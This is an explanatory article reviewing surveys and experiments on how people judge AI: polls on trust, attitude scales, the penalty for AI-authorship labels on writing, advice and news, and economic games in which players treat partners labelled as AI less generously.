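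Chatbot users are far more positive about the tool they use. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether chatbots help or hurt people's productivity. Of all adults, 30% said they help, 5% said they hurt and 14% said neither. Almost all the rest were non-users, so about six in ten users reported a benefit and one in ten a harm.

About six in ten Americans in the same survey lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. In the Gallup survey, the share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41% in a year. This kind of distrust is about aims more than competence, and the holiday-booking assistant that takes money from hotels shows why it can be reasonable. But it is distrust of people, as is much of the fear that CBS News describes. Most respondents worried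 that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more of them worried that people would use AI to harm others.

Few polls ask about an AI agent that makes a judgement about the respondent, but one of Quinnipiac's questions comes close. Even when told that AI could outperform humans at reading medical scans, 81% of respondents preferred a combination of human and AI to AI alone. That preference might be bias, or it might be a wish for a second check and for somebody to complain to if the reading is wrong.

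So a negative answer about one of these objects is not evidence of bias against another. A voter may oppose AI because she expects her brother to lose his job to it, and still judge a chatbot's advice on its merits.

### Attitude scales and implicit tests

Psychologists usually measure attitudes with a scale, a set of statements whose ratings they average, rather than a pollster's single question. A widely used one is the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway published in 2020. People rate how far they agree with each of its 20 statements, from 1 to 5. Twelve concern benefits, such as new economic opportunities, and eight concern drawbacks, such as AI being dangerous. Researchers reverse the scores on the drawbacks, so that a 4 becomes a 2 and a high number always means a favourable attitude. They then report a separate average for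 each group of statements.

Keeping the two averages separate distinguishes people whom Pew's question groups together. Someone who agrees strongly with every statement scores 5 on benefits and 1 on drawbacks, while someone with no opinion scores 3 on both. Both might tell Pew that they are equally concerned and excited.

The scale still leaves unclear what people are judging, because its statements cover organisations that use AI unethically, AI that spies on people, and AI that does a job better than an employee. Schepman and Rodway later found that people who distrust corporations show more negative attitudes on the scale. A low score may therefore reflect a person's view of companies as much as their view of AI.

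People can also misreport their attitudes, or not know them. The implicit association test is designed to avoid this problem by measuring how quickly participants sort words and pictures using two keys. If they are faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, researchers infer that they associate robots with unpleasantness.

In 2009 Karl MacDorman and colleagues gave such tests to staff at an American and a Japanese university. Both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots. Both also implicitly linked weapons more strongly to robots than to humans, although the Americans had said in a questionnaire that humans were more threatening.

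These results are weak evidence of a hidden dislike of AI agents. The participants categorized robots more than a decade before most people had used a chatbot, and a link between robots and weapons could come from films. The test is also relative, so a preference for humans may reflect warmth towards people without any hostility to machines. The results don't show whether people have similar associations with a chatbot they talk to every day.

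### What people compare AI with

Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and co-workers tested whether attitudes to AI change with the order of survey questions. They surveyed more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Participants rated how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI made the decision, and if human recruiters did. Half rated the AI first and half rated the humans first, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*.

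People worried less about AI when they had just thought about human recruiters, and more about human recruiters when they had just thought about AI, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. The announcement does not give the size of these shifts.

Their direction alone has a consequence for anyone who wants to measure bias. Let *A* be the average concern about AI among people who rate AI first, and *H* the concern about humans among people who rate humans first. Thinking about AI raises the later rating of humans by *h*, and thinking about humans lowers the later rating of AI by *a*. The extra concern about AI is then

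*A* − *H*, comparing only the first answers of the two groups

*A* − (*H* + *h*), within the group that rated AI first

(*A* − *a*) − *H*, within the group that rated humans first

With invented values of 50 for *A*, 40 for *H* and 4 for each shift, the extra concern is 10 points when different people judge the AI and the humans, but only 6 when the same people judge both. In most of the polls above, respondents answered questions about AI without a human alternative. For hiring, at least, people judge AI most harshly in that format.

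For *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (2025), Nikolova and Angrisani had 1,491 Americans read three short news excerpts in spring 2024, one each on language, medicine and dating. Half, chosen at random, read about the language models behind ChatGPT, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The rest read about scientific advances in the same fields that did not involve AI, such as research on how babies learn to talk.

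People trusted the AI advances less. The gap was widest for dating and narrowest for medicine, contrary to the common assumption that people resist AI most where the stakes are highest. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* reports that people's understanding of the advance, its perceived benefit to society, and their fear or excitement together account for about 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in language. In medicine the main factor was a lack of excitement, in dating it was a lack of perceived benefit, and in language it was fear. The experiment did not vary these factors, so the percentages reflect correlations and do not establish causes.

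The experiment isn't a clean test of bias, even though people were assigned their reading at random, because the two groups read about different things. A reader could distrust a language model more than a finding about babies because only the model is a product that might take over someone's work, such as a translator's. That wouldn't require holding anything against AI as such. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show that news about AI lowers trust.

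Mistrust of AI in this experiment was higher among older people, which seems to contradict the recent polls. The difference is probably due to when the experiment was run. Pew's 2024 survey also found an age gap, with 59% of people aged 65 and over more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 39% of those under 30. By 2026, the older group was still at 59%, but the younger group had risen to 55%.

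### Dislike without a fixed behaviour

Gallup comes closest to asking about bias, because it asks whether AI does certain tasks better or worse than humans. Respondents still rate AI as worse at most of them, including medical advice, although the share who rate it worse at medical advice has fallen by five percentage points since 2023. But a test of bias requires the AI and the doctor to give the same advice, and Gallup's respondents are comparing an imagined AI with an imagined doctor.

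Polls also can't show whether trust in AI is calibrated, because pollsters don't check the accuracy of the answers people get. The fifth of Americans who trust AI-generated information most of the time may be too few or too many.

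## Experiments that change only the source label

Gallup's respondents had to imagine both the doctor and the AI, but participants in a label experiment judge a real text, such as a poem, an apology or a medical answer. Only the source label differs between groups. A computer assigns the labels at random, and the researcher compares the groups' average ratings. Random assignment makes the groups alike in taste and opinion of AI, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups get larger. A gap too large to be chance must therefore come from the label.

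Comparing a human label with an AI label measures negative bias. Some researchers instead compare no label with an AI label, which measures what happens when a website starts to mark its AI content. That result depends on what readers had assumed about the unmarked content.

### True source and stated source

If an AI wrote every text in an experiment, the ratings can show how much the AI label lowers them, but not how the AI's writing compares with a person's. A fuller design varies the true source and the stated source independently, as Ishowo-Oloko and co-workers did in their cooperation game. People write half the texts and an AI writes the other half, and each text is labeled as human-written for some readers and AI-written for others. The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented.

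| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| An AI wrote it | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Here the AI's texts score 0.6 points higher than the human's under either label, and the AI label lowers scores by 0.6 points whoever wrote the text. Someone who compared only the truthfully labelled texts would see both score 5.0 and might conclude that readers had no bias.

Yin and colleagues (2024) found roughly this pattern when they studied whether a reply makes people feel heard. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, participants generally rated the AI's replies as more supportive than those from people, but this advantage disappeared when they believed an AI had replied. When all the labels were true, participants felt equally heard by the AI and by people.

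The highest number in the table is for AI-written text labeled as human. A company that signs its chatbot's replies with a person's name, like the letting agency with its "Emma", gets the better writing and avoids the penalty for an AI label.

Rubin and colleagues (2025) used the simpler design, in which an AI wrote every reply and only the label varied. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants found the replies more empathetic when they were labeled as human. They also found a "human" reply less empathetic the more they suspected that its author had used AI to edit it. This second result is a correlation, and the causation may run the other way, since a reply that feels cold could make someone suspect AI involvement. As the title indicates, people given a choice still preferred empathy from a human, so a good rating for an AI's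 reply doesn't mean that people would have asked the AI for one.

### The penalty on creative writing

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. In the first, in March 2023, 1,342 Americans each read one of six poems by ChatGPT. Some were told that ChatGPT had written the poem and others that "a poet" had. Those told it was ChatGPT's rated it lower on quality, creativity and enjoyment. The penalty usually remained in later experiments that described the human author only as "a participant in a prior study", which suggests that readers weren't simply deferring to a professional's expertise.

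Across all 16 experiments, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, enough to take a story from 5.0 to about 4.7, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Results varied between experiments. In the second, with 2,755 readers, the label reduced enjoyment but had no significant effect on ratings of creativity or quality.

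The researchers spent much of the project trying to change the size of the penalty. They replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots, and asked some readers to judge coherence instead of artistry. They had people read about AI's emotional or intellectual abilities first. They also gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture, which seemed to increase the penalty in one experiment but had no effect in two repeats with about 900 people each. None of these changes had a reliable effect. The penalty also did not vary consistently with readers' demographics or familiarity with AI.

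The last experiment tested whether the label had only drawn attention to real faults in ChatGPT's stories, which may have been mediocre. It used five prize-winning short stories by human authors from 2018 to 2022. Among 1,572 readers, the false AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points.

Raj and his co-authors think the label makes writing seem less authentic. In every experiment that measured authenticity, differences in perceived authenticity could statistically account for the penalty. This is plausible, because someone reading a poem about regret may want it to come from a person who has regretted something. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty, because the researchers randomised the labels but not how authentic the writing seemed. A reader who already dislikes a story may give it lower ratings on every question, including authenticity.

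Wanting a poem to come from a person isn't a mistake about its quality, and it is little evidence of whether the same reader would follow an AI's pension advice. Readers also gave up nothing to make most of these ratings. In one experiment, 864 people could give up ten cents of their bonus to read another sample by the same kind of author, and the label made no significant difference to how many did. This is only weak evidence that behaviour differs from ratings, because the AI label alone had no clear effect on ratings of appeal in that experiment either.

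### People who admit to using AI

The label often describes a person who used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied how people judge someone who discloses this. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell in all 13 of their experiments, which involved more than 5,000 participants. Soares, writing on a vendor's blog, reports that trust fell by 16% among students judging professors, 18% among investors judging advertisements and 20% among clients judging graphic designers. Trust fell however the disclosure was worded, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. It fell less among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate.

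Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust by legitimacy, meaning whether people see the work as done in a proper and accepted way. A student who learns that software graded her essay may feel that the professor skipped part of the job, even if she thinks the software graded it well. The result therefore concerns trust in people who use AI and is a poor measure of trust in an AI agent.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary messages. It collected 990 evaluations from 261 people, who judged the writers of six kinds of message. Disclosing AI help generally made a writer seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable.

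Losing trust by disclosing AI use gives people a reason not to disclose it. Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that people lose even more trust if they are exposed later than if they admit to using AI at the start, as the University of Arizona also notes. But this is a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely enough. If exposure loses them twice as much trust as disclosure, people who stay silent still lose less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below one half.

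People seem unlikely to suspect AI when nobody tells them who wrote a message. Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested this in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, and Molnar describes the experiments in Samoa News' *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*. More than 1,300 Americans read AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology. One group believed a person had written them, a second believed an AI had, and a third believed it could have been either. A fourth group received no information about the source, as in everyday life.

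People who knew that an AI had written the message called its sender lazy and insincere, while those who believed that a person had written it called the sender genuine and thoughtful. People who were told nothing about who wrote the message judged the sender as favourably as the group with the human label. Those who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious of unlabelled messages than other people, but they were slightly more forgiving when they knew that an AI had written the message.

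So even if the letting agency sent its program's replies unsigned, most tenants would probably assume that someone in the office had written them.

### Dislike of AI or a preference for people

A gap between a human label and an AI label could mean that readers mark the AI down or that they mark the person up. Researchers try to separate the two with an unlabelled group. Let *H*, *N* and *A* be the average ratings under a human label, no label and an AI label. Then

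*H* − *A* = (*H* − *N*) + (*N* − *A*)

The first bracket measures human favouritism, the bonus for a human label, and the second measures AI aversion, the penalty for an AI label.

In Zhang and Gosline's (2023) experiments on persuasive writing such as advertisements, people rated a text higher when they knew a human expert had written it, but learning that AI was involved did not lower their ratings. Zhu and Molnar found the opposite. The human label did not raise ratings, so the whole gap between the two labels came from the AI label lowering them.

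These results are hard to interpret because an unlabelled text is not neutral. Suppose a share *q* of readers assume that a person wrote it and the rest assume that an AI did, and that each reader rates it accordingly. Then

*N* = *qH* + (1 − *q*)*A*

which gives

*H* − *N* = (1 − *q*)(*H* − *A*)

*N* − *A* = *q*(*H* − *A*)

The split between favouritism and aversion then depends entirely on *q*, which is a guess about authorship rather than an attitude to humans or AI. In Zhu and Molnar's experiments nearly everyone seems to have assumed a human author, so *q* was close to 1. The gap would have looked like aversion even if readers felt no hostility to AI and only favoured people.

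This can't easily explain Zhang and Gosline's result, because most readers in 2023 would have had to assume that unlabelled advertisements came from an AI. A more likely reason is the word "expert", which implies skill as well as being human, so part of the bonus may have been for the skill.

The distinction matters in practice even if its psychology remains unclear. If unlabelled AI text already gets the same ratings as text with a human label, an exploiter gains by leaving out the AI label, and a rule requiring AI labels would address this. If only a human label raises ratings, the exploiter has to claim falsely that a person wrote the text, which calls for a ban on impersonation.

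### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

The label "AI-generated" might appear both on an article in which a journalist had a chatbot tidy a paragraph and on thousands of articles that a website publishes unread. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested how readers interpret the label on news headlines. According to the summary in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), it made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false, because people assumed an AI had made up the entire story.

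On this account, much of the penalty arises because readers assume no editor was involved. That could be a sensible response to a vague label, and a more exact label should reduce the penalty. Some evidence supports this. In an experiment with 415 people, readers found a news item most credible when it was labeled "AI-influenced" and least credible when it was labeled "AI-generated". *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied the level of detail in disclosures on news articles and also found that only some of the disclosures lowered trust.

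But outside news, human involvement doesn't always help. Raj and his co-authors told some readers that a person had written the prize-winning stories with an AI's help. This label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points, the same as the label that credited the AI alone.

Reis and colleagues (2024) found the same for medical advice in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. They labeled the advice as coming from a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together, and showed each label to 350 people. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability (*d* = 0.28) and empathy (*d* = 0.27), but people found the advice just as easy to understand. They rated advice with the combined label no higher than advice with the AI label.

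Medical advice is factual, so the results for it don't fit the idea that people want a human editor for facts but no AI at all in art. The label "human + AI" may not have made clear that a doctor had checked the answer. A label such as "a doctor reviewed and approved this AI answer" would better test Altay and Gilardi's explanation, because it explicitly rules out full automation.

### Labels with little effect

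In October 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues showed each of 3,223 Americans a social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw no label, and others saw one of four: "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" or "False". Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task and then rated how much they believed the post's claim. A second experiment, with 4,356 people, used labels that both described how the image was made and warned that it could mislead.

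The labels reduced belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. These averages overstate the effect of a plain AI label. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half as much as "Manipulated" (0.27). If the scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.14 would mean that a random person who saw the label would be more sceptical than a random person who didn't only about 54% of the time.

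The plain AI label also had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. This result resembles the gap between what people say about AI and what they do, but both measures here came from questionnaires. People also share posts for reasons other than believing them, such as finding them funny.

All the images were misleading, so believing them less was always an improvement. A label that made people doubt everything would have done as well in this test as one that helped them recognise a fake.

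In *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, an experiment on AI-generated videos, Liu and Lu (2026) showed 617 people a video with or without an AI label. The label made the video seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or on willingness to use such content.

Sometimes a label has no effect because people don't see it. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 774 German adults read a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. For about half of them, a sentence directly below the text stated that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it, while the others saw no source. The label made no significant difference to how trustworthy or interesting people found the text, how well they thought they understood it, or whether they intended to follow or share it.

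Later the researchers asked whether the text had named its author. Only 41.5% of those who had seen the label correctly identified the AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to do so. (Some of the others may have read the sentence and forgotten it by the time of the question, after they had rated the text and drafted a message to a friend about it.)

The overlooked label limits what the null result shows about bias. König and colleagues planned their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. If the label affects only the people who notice it, the average effect is 0.415 times the effect on them. An average of 0.2 would then require an effect of 0.48 among those who noticed, larger than most effects in this field. If the label instead lowered their trust by 0.28, as much as the AI label lowered the perceived reliability of medical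 advice, the average effect would be only about 0.12. An experiment of this size would detect that roughly one time in three.

The result for trust also depended on whom the researchers counted. Of the 828 people they recruited, 54 said at the end that their answers should not be used. The label had a significant effect on trustworthiness with those 54 included, but not without them. That difference is a reason to treat the question as open, especially since nobody in the experiment saw a human label.

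The experiment is more informative as a test of disclosure, because real websites also put disclosures in small print, where many readers will miss them. An operator could comply with a disclosure rule while most users don't know they are reading an AI's text.

However, readers who notice a source label aren't always influenced by it. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) told readers the source three times, but a misleading article on economics still influenced them about equally under a human and an AI byline.

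### Friendly and hostile messages

An average penalty can hide that people discount some messages and not others. University of Michigan researchers, including Molnar, ran two experiments with more than 1,000 people on friendly and hostile AI-written messages. According to WEMU's *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*, participants doubted the authenticity of AI-written gratitude and friendliness but considered angry or hostile AI-written messages just as authentic as those written by a person.

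The researchers had expected people to doubt both hostile messages and compliments, because an AI makes either easy to produce. Molnar suggests that recipients of a hostile message focus on what went wrong, while recipients of a compliment wonder what the sender wants.

Suppose two business partners have fallen out and each suspects the other of using a chatbot to write emails. An apology would then do little to repair the relationship, but an insult would still do its full damage. A third party who wanted the partnership to fail could have an AI write angry emails in one partner's name. The other partner's suspicion of AI would not reduce the harm from these emails, but it would weaken any attempt at reconciliation.

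Other experiments had less bleak results. Labelling a message as written with AI help made senders who apologised seem less warm, but it also made senders who blamed someone seem less cold. The researchers think that AI help makes any message weaker evidence of its sender's character, whether good or bad. The two findings may be compatible because they concern different judgements. A person might accept that an angry email expresses real anger and still think less badly of a sender who let AI choose the words. Researchers would have to measure what recipients do next, such as whether they end the partnership, to know whether suspicion helps a forger.

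### True and false posts

An AI label protects readers if it makes them doubt false claims more than true ones. An experiment in China in spring 2024 tested this with 433 people, who each read eight short posts about food safety and disease. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four from accurate information and four from rumours that experts had debunked. A random selection of the posts carried a red AI label, and participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

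The label lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.21 points and raised the credibility of the false ones. Readers who saw the label were therefore worse at telling true from false. The researchers suggest that the label makes false claims seem factual by activating the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective. They think it also makes true explanations seem to lack human expertise.

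A negative attitude to AI gave little protection against false posts. The label lowered the credibility of true posts more among participants with more negative attitudes. It raised the credibility of false posts about food less among them, but their attitudes made no significant difference for false posts about disease. These participants resemble User B in the first section, whose caution meant ignoring a lot of good advice.

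If the result is general, someone selling a fake cure would gain by labelling the advertisement as AI-generated. But the result may instead come from how the researchers chose the posts. They kept only true posts that averaged above 3.5 for credibility in a trial run and false posts that averaged between 1.5 and 2.5. Readers who become less sure of their judgement tend to move towards the middle of the scale, which is 3. If the label made people less certain, ratings of the true posts would fall and ratings of the false posts would rise, even if nobody thought of machines as objective. The experiment included no convincing lies, which are what a competent fraudster would use. Under this explanation, a convincing lie would start above 3 and the label would make it less credible, like a true post.

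## Economic games with partners labelled as AI

Economic games attach money to how people treat a partner labelled as AI, whereas a reader gives up nothing by marking down a poem because an AI wrote it. A player who offers a partner less keeps the difference and the partner receives less, so researchers can measure the label's effect in pounds.

Using money also makes the results hard to interpret, because it is not obvious that anyone loses when a program earns less. Someone who shortchanges an AI may have nothing against it and see no victim.

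### Bargaining in groups of three

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people in the United States bargained in groups of three. Each group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could settle the division and leave the third with nothing. A deal became final once at least two players had held to it for ten seconds. Each point was worth 25.5p at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Groups played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

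The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human and nobody knew their own label. Apart from chance differences, players labelled AI therefore had the same abilities and incentives as the others, and could behave differently only in response to how the others treated them.

In groups that mixed the labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round and players labelled human earned £0.879, a gap of about 18% (*d* = 0.44). A player could lose out by being left out of the deal or by getting a poor share of it. Players labelled AI were in the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. When they were in it, they averaged £0.873, compared with £0.996. The gap splits as follows:

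from exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × (0.996 + 0.873)/2 ≈ £0.044

from worse terms: (0.996 − 0.873) × (0.882 + 0.835)/2 ≈ £0.106

Worse terms therefore account for 71% of the gap. (The parts add up to £0.150 instead of £0.154 because this calculation weights every round equally, not every player.) In an earlier experiment with the same kind of bargaining, women also earned less than men, but mostly because the others left them out.

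Players labelled AI were offered worse terms from the start. When players labelled human faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, they first offered 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the AI. Players labelled AI did much the same, offering 3.23 to the human and 2.58 to the AI. Even in deals that all three players accepted, those labelled AI got about 12p less. They had reason to accept a poor share because the other two could have closed the deal without them.

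Players averaged £0.805 per round in groups where everyone was labelled human. In mixed groups, players labelled human earned about 7p more than that, and players labelled AI earned about 8p less. The pot was fixed, so one player could only earn more if another earned less, and these figures can't separate dislike of AI from a preference for people.

Before the experiment, Godazgar and her co-authors had also registered a prediction that players would keep more for themselves in two-person deals with an AI. Players kept 5.37 points on average with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one, so any effect is small. The difference is not significant on the two-sided test that Godazgar and colleagues report (*p* = 0.089, where 0.05 is the usual limit). The one-sided test in their registered plan gives *p* = 0.044 for points but 0.076 for money.

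About 30% of the people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, mostly because they dropped out. The published counts do not show whether this depended on the label. Only 9% of those who remained said they had doubted that the "AI" players were AI.

The players may have disliked AI, expected an AI to settle for less, or thought that nobody would miss the money. The results of this game are consistent with all three explanations, but results from other games rule some of them out for particular decisions.

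### Five games with ChatGPT as a stand-in

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in pairs. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players, a real person who received whatever ChatGPT earned. In most versions of the experiment, participants made each choice twice, once in case their partner decided and once in case ChatGPT did.

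In the trust game, the first player sent either nothing or 2 units, which tripled to 6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The stag hunt also rewards joint cooperation, but a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too. In the coordination game, both players picked one of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one. In the ultimatum game, one player proposed how to split 10 units and the other could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

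| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sends money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

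People treated ChatGPT worse than a person in every game, though usually only slightly. Participants who could not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as they would towards a person, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT often. But these participants made only one choice per decision, and asking people to answer separately for a human and an AI may prompt them to draw a distinction they would not otherwise make.

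### What players expect from an AI

The coordination game probably turned out as it did because people had less idea which planet ChatGPT would name. Greed can't explain the result, since a player who fails to match a partner loses money too.

Expectations also matter in the stag hunt. A selfish player who is sure that the partner will cooperate should also cooperate, which earns 8 units instead of 5. ChatGPT always cooperated, so the 30% who held back when it was deciding each lost out on 3 units. The same mild distrust was more sensible in the trust game, where ChatGPT returned little of what people sent.

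People also bring expectations other than distrust to these games. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game in April 2024. Three players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects an average of 50 should guess about 33. But if the others think the same way, the best guess falls to about 22, and so on down to zero. A low guess therefore suggests that a player expects the opponents to reason many steps ahead.

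The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Three chose zero against students, and 11 chose zero against the chatbots. Six of the 11 explained their choice by mentioning the chatbots' ability to reason. Four said they expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing zero, so that all three players would share the prize. This expectation is strange because cooperation creates no extra money in this game, and four people are too few to show how common it is.

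The order of the games may explain part of the difference. Everyone played against students first, so they had more time to work out the game before they played against the chatbots. In the three sessions where the matching game against students came late, the gap shrank to about 4 points and was no longer significant.

The 2023 versions of both chatbots chose 50, so the students who expected flawless reasoning were wrong. Their error did not affect their result, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50.

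These findings fit the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are objective and precise. People may expect an AI to be good at arithmetic but still be unsure whether it will keep its side of a bargain. In Dvorak's experiment, participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 versus 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4).

### Taking advantage of a cooperative AI

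Expectations about a partner's choice no longer matter once the player knows what the partner chose. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) used this situation to compare 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The American data came from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus and other colleagues, 2021). Each person played one game, with either a human or an AI.

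In one version of the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with none for the first player. The AI cooperated at the same rate as people had in that role.

American first players trusted an AI about as often as they trusted a person (78% against 74%). Among second players whose partner had already trusted them, 75% shared the points with a human but only 34% shared them with an AI. Those who kept the points from an AI had no reason to fear betrayal, because it had already made its choice.

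In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49% of Americans cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. The difference is significant on the one-sided test the researchers used, but not quite on a two-sided test. The evidence for exploitation is much stronger in the trust game.

In the trust game in Japan, 66% of trusted second players shared with a human and 56% with an AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates were almost identical (41% and 42%). Neither difference was significant. Karpus and colleagues conclude that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan, but their data don't establish this, because a real gap of ten percentage points could fail to reach significance in groups of this size. The trust game shows that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. However, the Japanese players were recruited from a different online labour market, so nationality may not be the only difference between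 the groups.

After the game, players rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited an AI reported almost no guilt (0.7 on average), while Japanese players who had done the same reported 2.5. *People do not feel guilty about exploiting machines* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had already described this lack of guilt. Guilt is a plausible reason for the difference between the countries, but Karpus and his co-authors measured it only after players had made their choice. Players who had exploited their partner may have understated their guilt.

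People can exploit AI more than they exploit humans, even when they cooperate with both about equally often. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), 402 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as humans or bots. They cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with bots 49% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Participants also predicted what each partner would do. Of the defections against bots, 40.6% were exploitative, meaning that the player expected the partner to cooperate, compared with 29.5% of defections against humans.

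As a share of all choices, exploitation rose from about 14% against humans to 21% against bots, while defection by players who expected the partner to defect fell from about 34% to 30%. These changes partly cancelled out, so a researcher who counted only cooperation would have seen little bias. The partner's gender label affected cooperation more than the AI label did. People cooperated with female bots 55% of the time and with male bots 40%.

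### When a person receives the AI's money

The description of the AI in Karpus's games did not mention anyone who would receive its points. An American who took all 100 points could reasonably think that nobody was worse off. By that reasoning, it is more surprising that 34% shared than that the rest did not.

In Dvorak's trust game, a real person received the money that players returned. Players returned 8% less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them, whereas in Karpus's American sample, less than half as many players shared with an AI as with a human. The comparison is rough because the samples and choices differed, but it suggests that players exploit AI much less when they know that a person would lose money.

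Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, varied whether a human benefited from an algorithm's earnings in an ultimatum game. People generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but they were more willing to give up some of their own earnings when a human benefited from the algorithm's.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studied longer negotiations with 78 people in Osaka. Two players divided 100 points. The second player could reject the opening offer and make a counteroffer, and the first player could then make one last proposal. Each delay reduced the points' value. A third of the participants bargained with other people and the rest with GPT-5.4.

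For half of the participants who played the AI, the AI's points affected nobody's payment. The other half learned that they might be paid what an AI earned in another participant's game instead of their own earnings. They could infer that the points they gave their AI opponent might go to another participant, although the researchers did not say so.

People made average opening offers of 41.7 points to humans, 38.2 to the AI whose points went to nobody and 38.3 to the AI whose points might go to a person. A possible human beneficiary therefore did not make people's offers to the AI more generous, but it did make them more likely to accept unfair offers (those below 50 points) from it. They accepted 98% of unfair offers from the AI with a beneficiary, compared with 86% from the AI without one and 85% from humans.

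Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position outweighed any concern for the beneficiary. Another possible reason is that a low offer only shifts a few points from one side to the other, while a rejection can destroy money that a person would have received. The finding about rejections needs to be tested in a larger experiment, because only 26 people played in each condition. The significance test treats their repeated decisions as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

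In the three-player game, Godazgar and her co-authors told half of the participants that the AI players were independent agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap in earnings was £0.160 per round with the first description and £0.148 with the second. The second description did not clearly reduce the gap, though the data narrowly fail to rule out a small effect of the size the researchers had set as worth detecting. This fits the result from Osaka, where knowing that a person might benefit did not raise offers either.

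The belief that nobody is harmed therefore seems to explain some of the harsh treatment of AI, particularly when people take everything or reject an offer, but much less of the tendency to offer an AI a slightly smaller share.

### Paying to punish or avoid an AI

If people were hostile to AI, some of them should be willing to lose money to hurt it. They can do this in the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing.

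Two experiments found little sign of hostility toward AI partners. In Dvorak's experiment, the smallest offer people would accept from ChatGPT was almost the same as from a person. In an experiment in Osaka, people were no more likely to reject unfair offers from an AI than from a human. In the last five rounds they were less likely to reject the AI's, and they reported less anger when bargaining with it.

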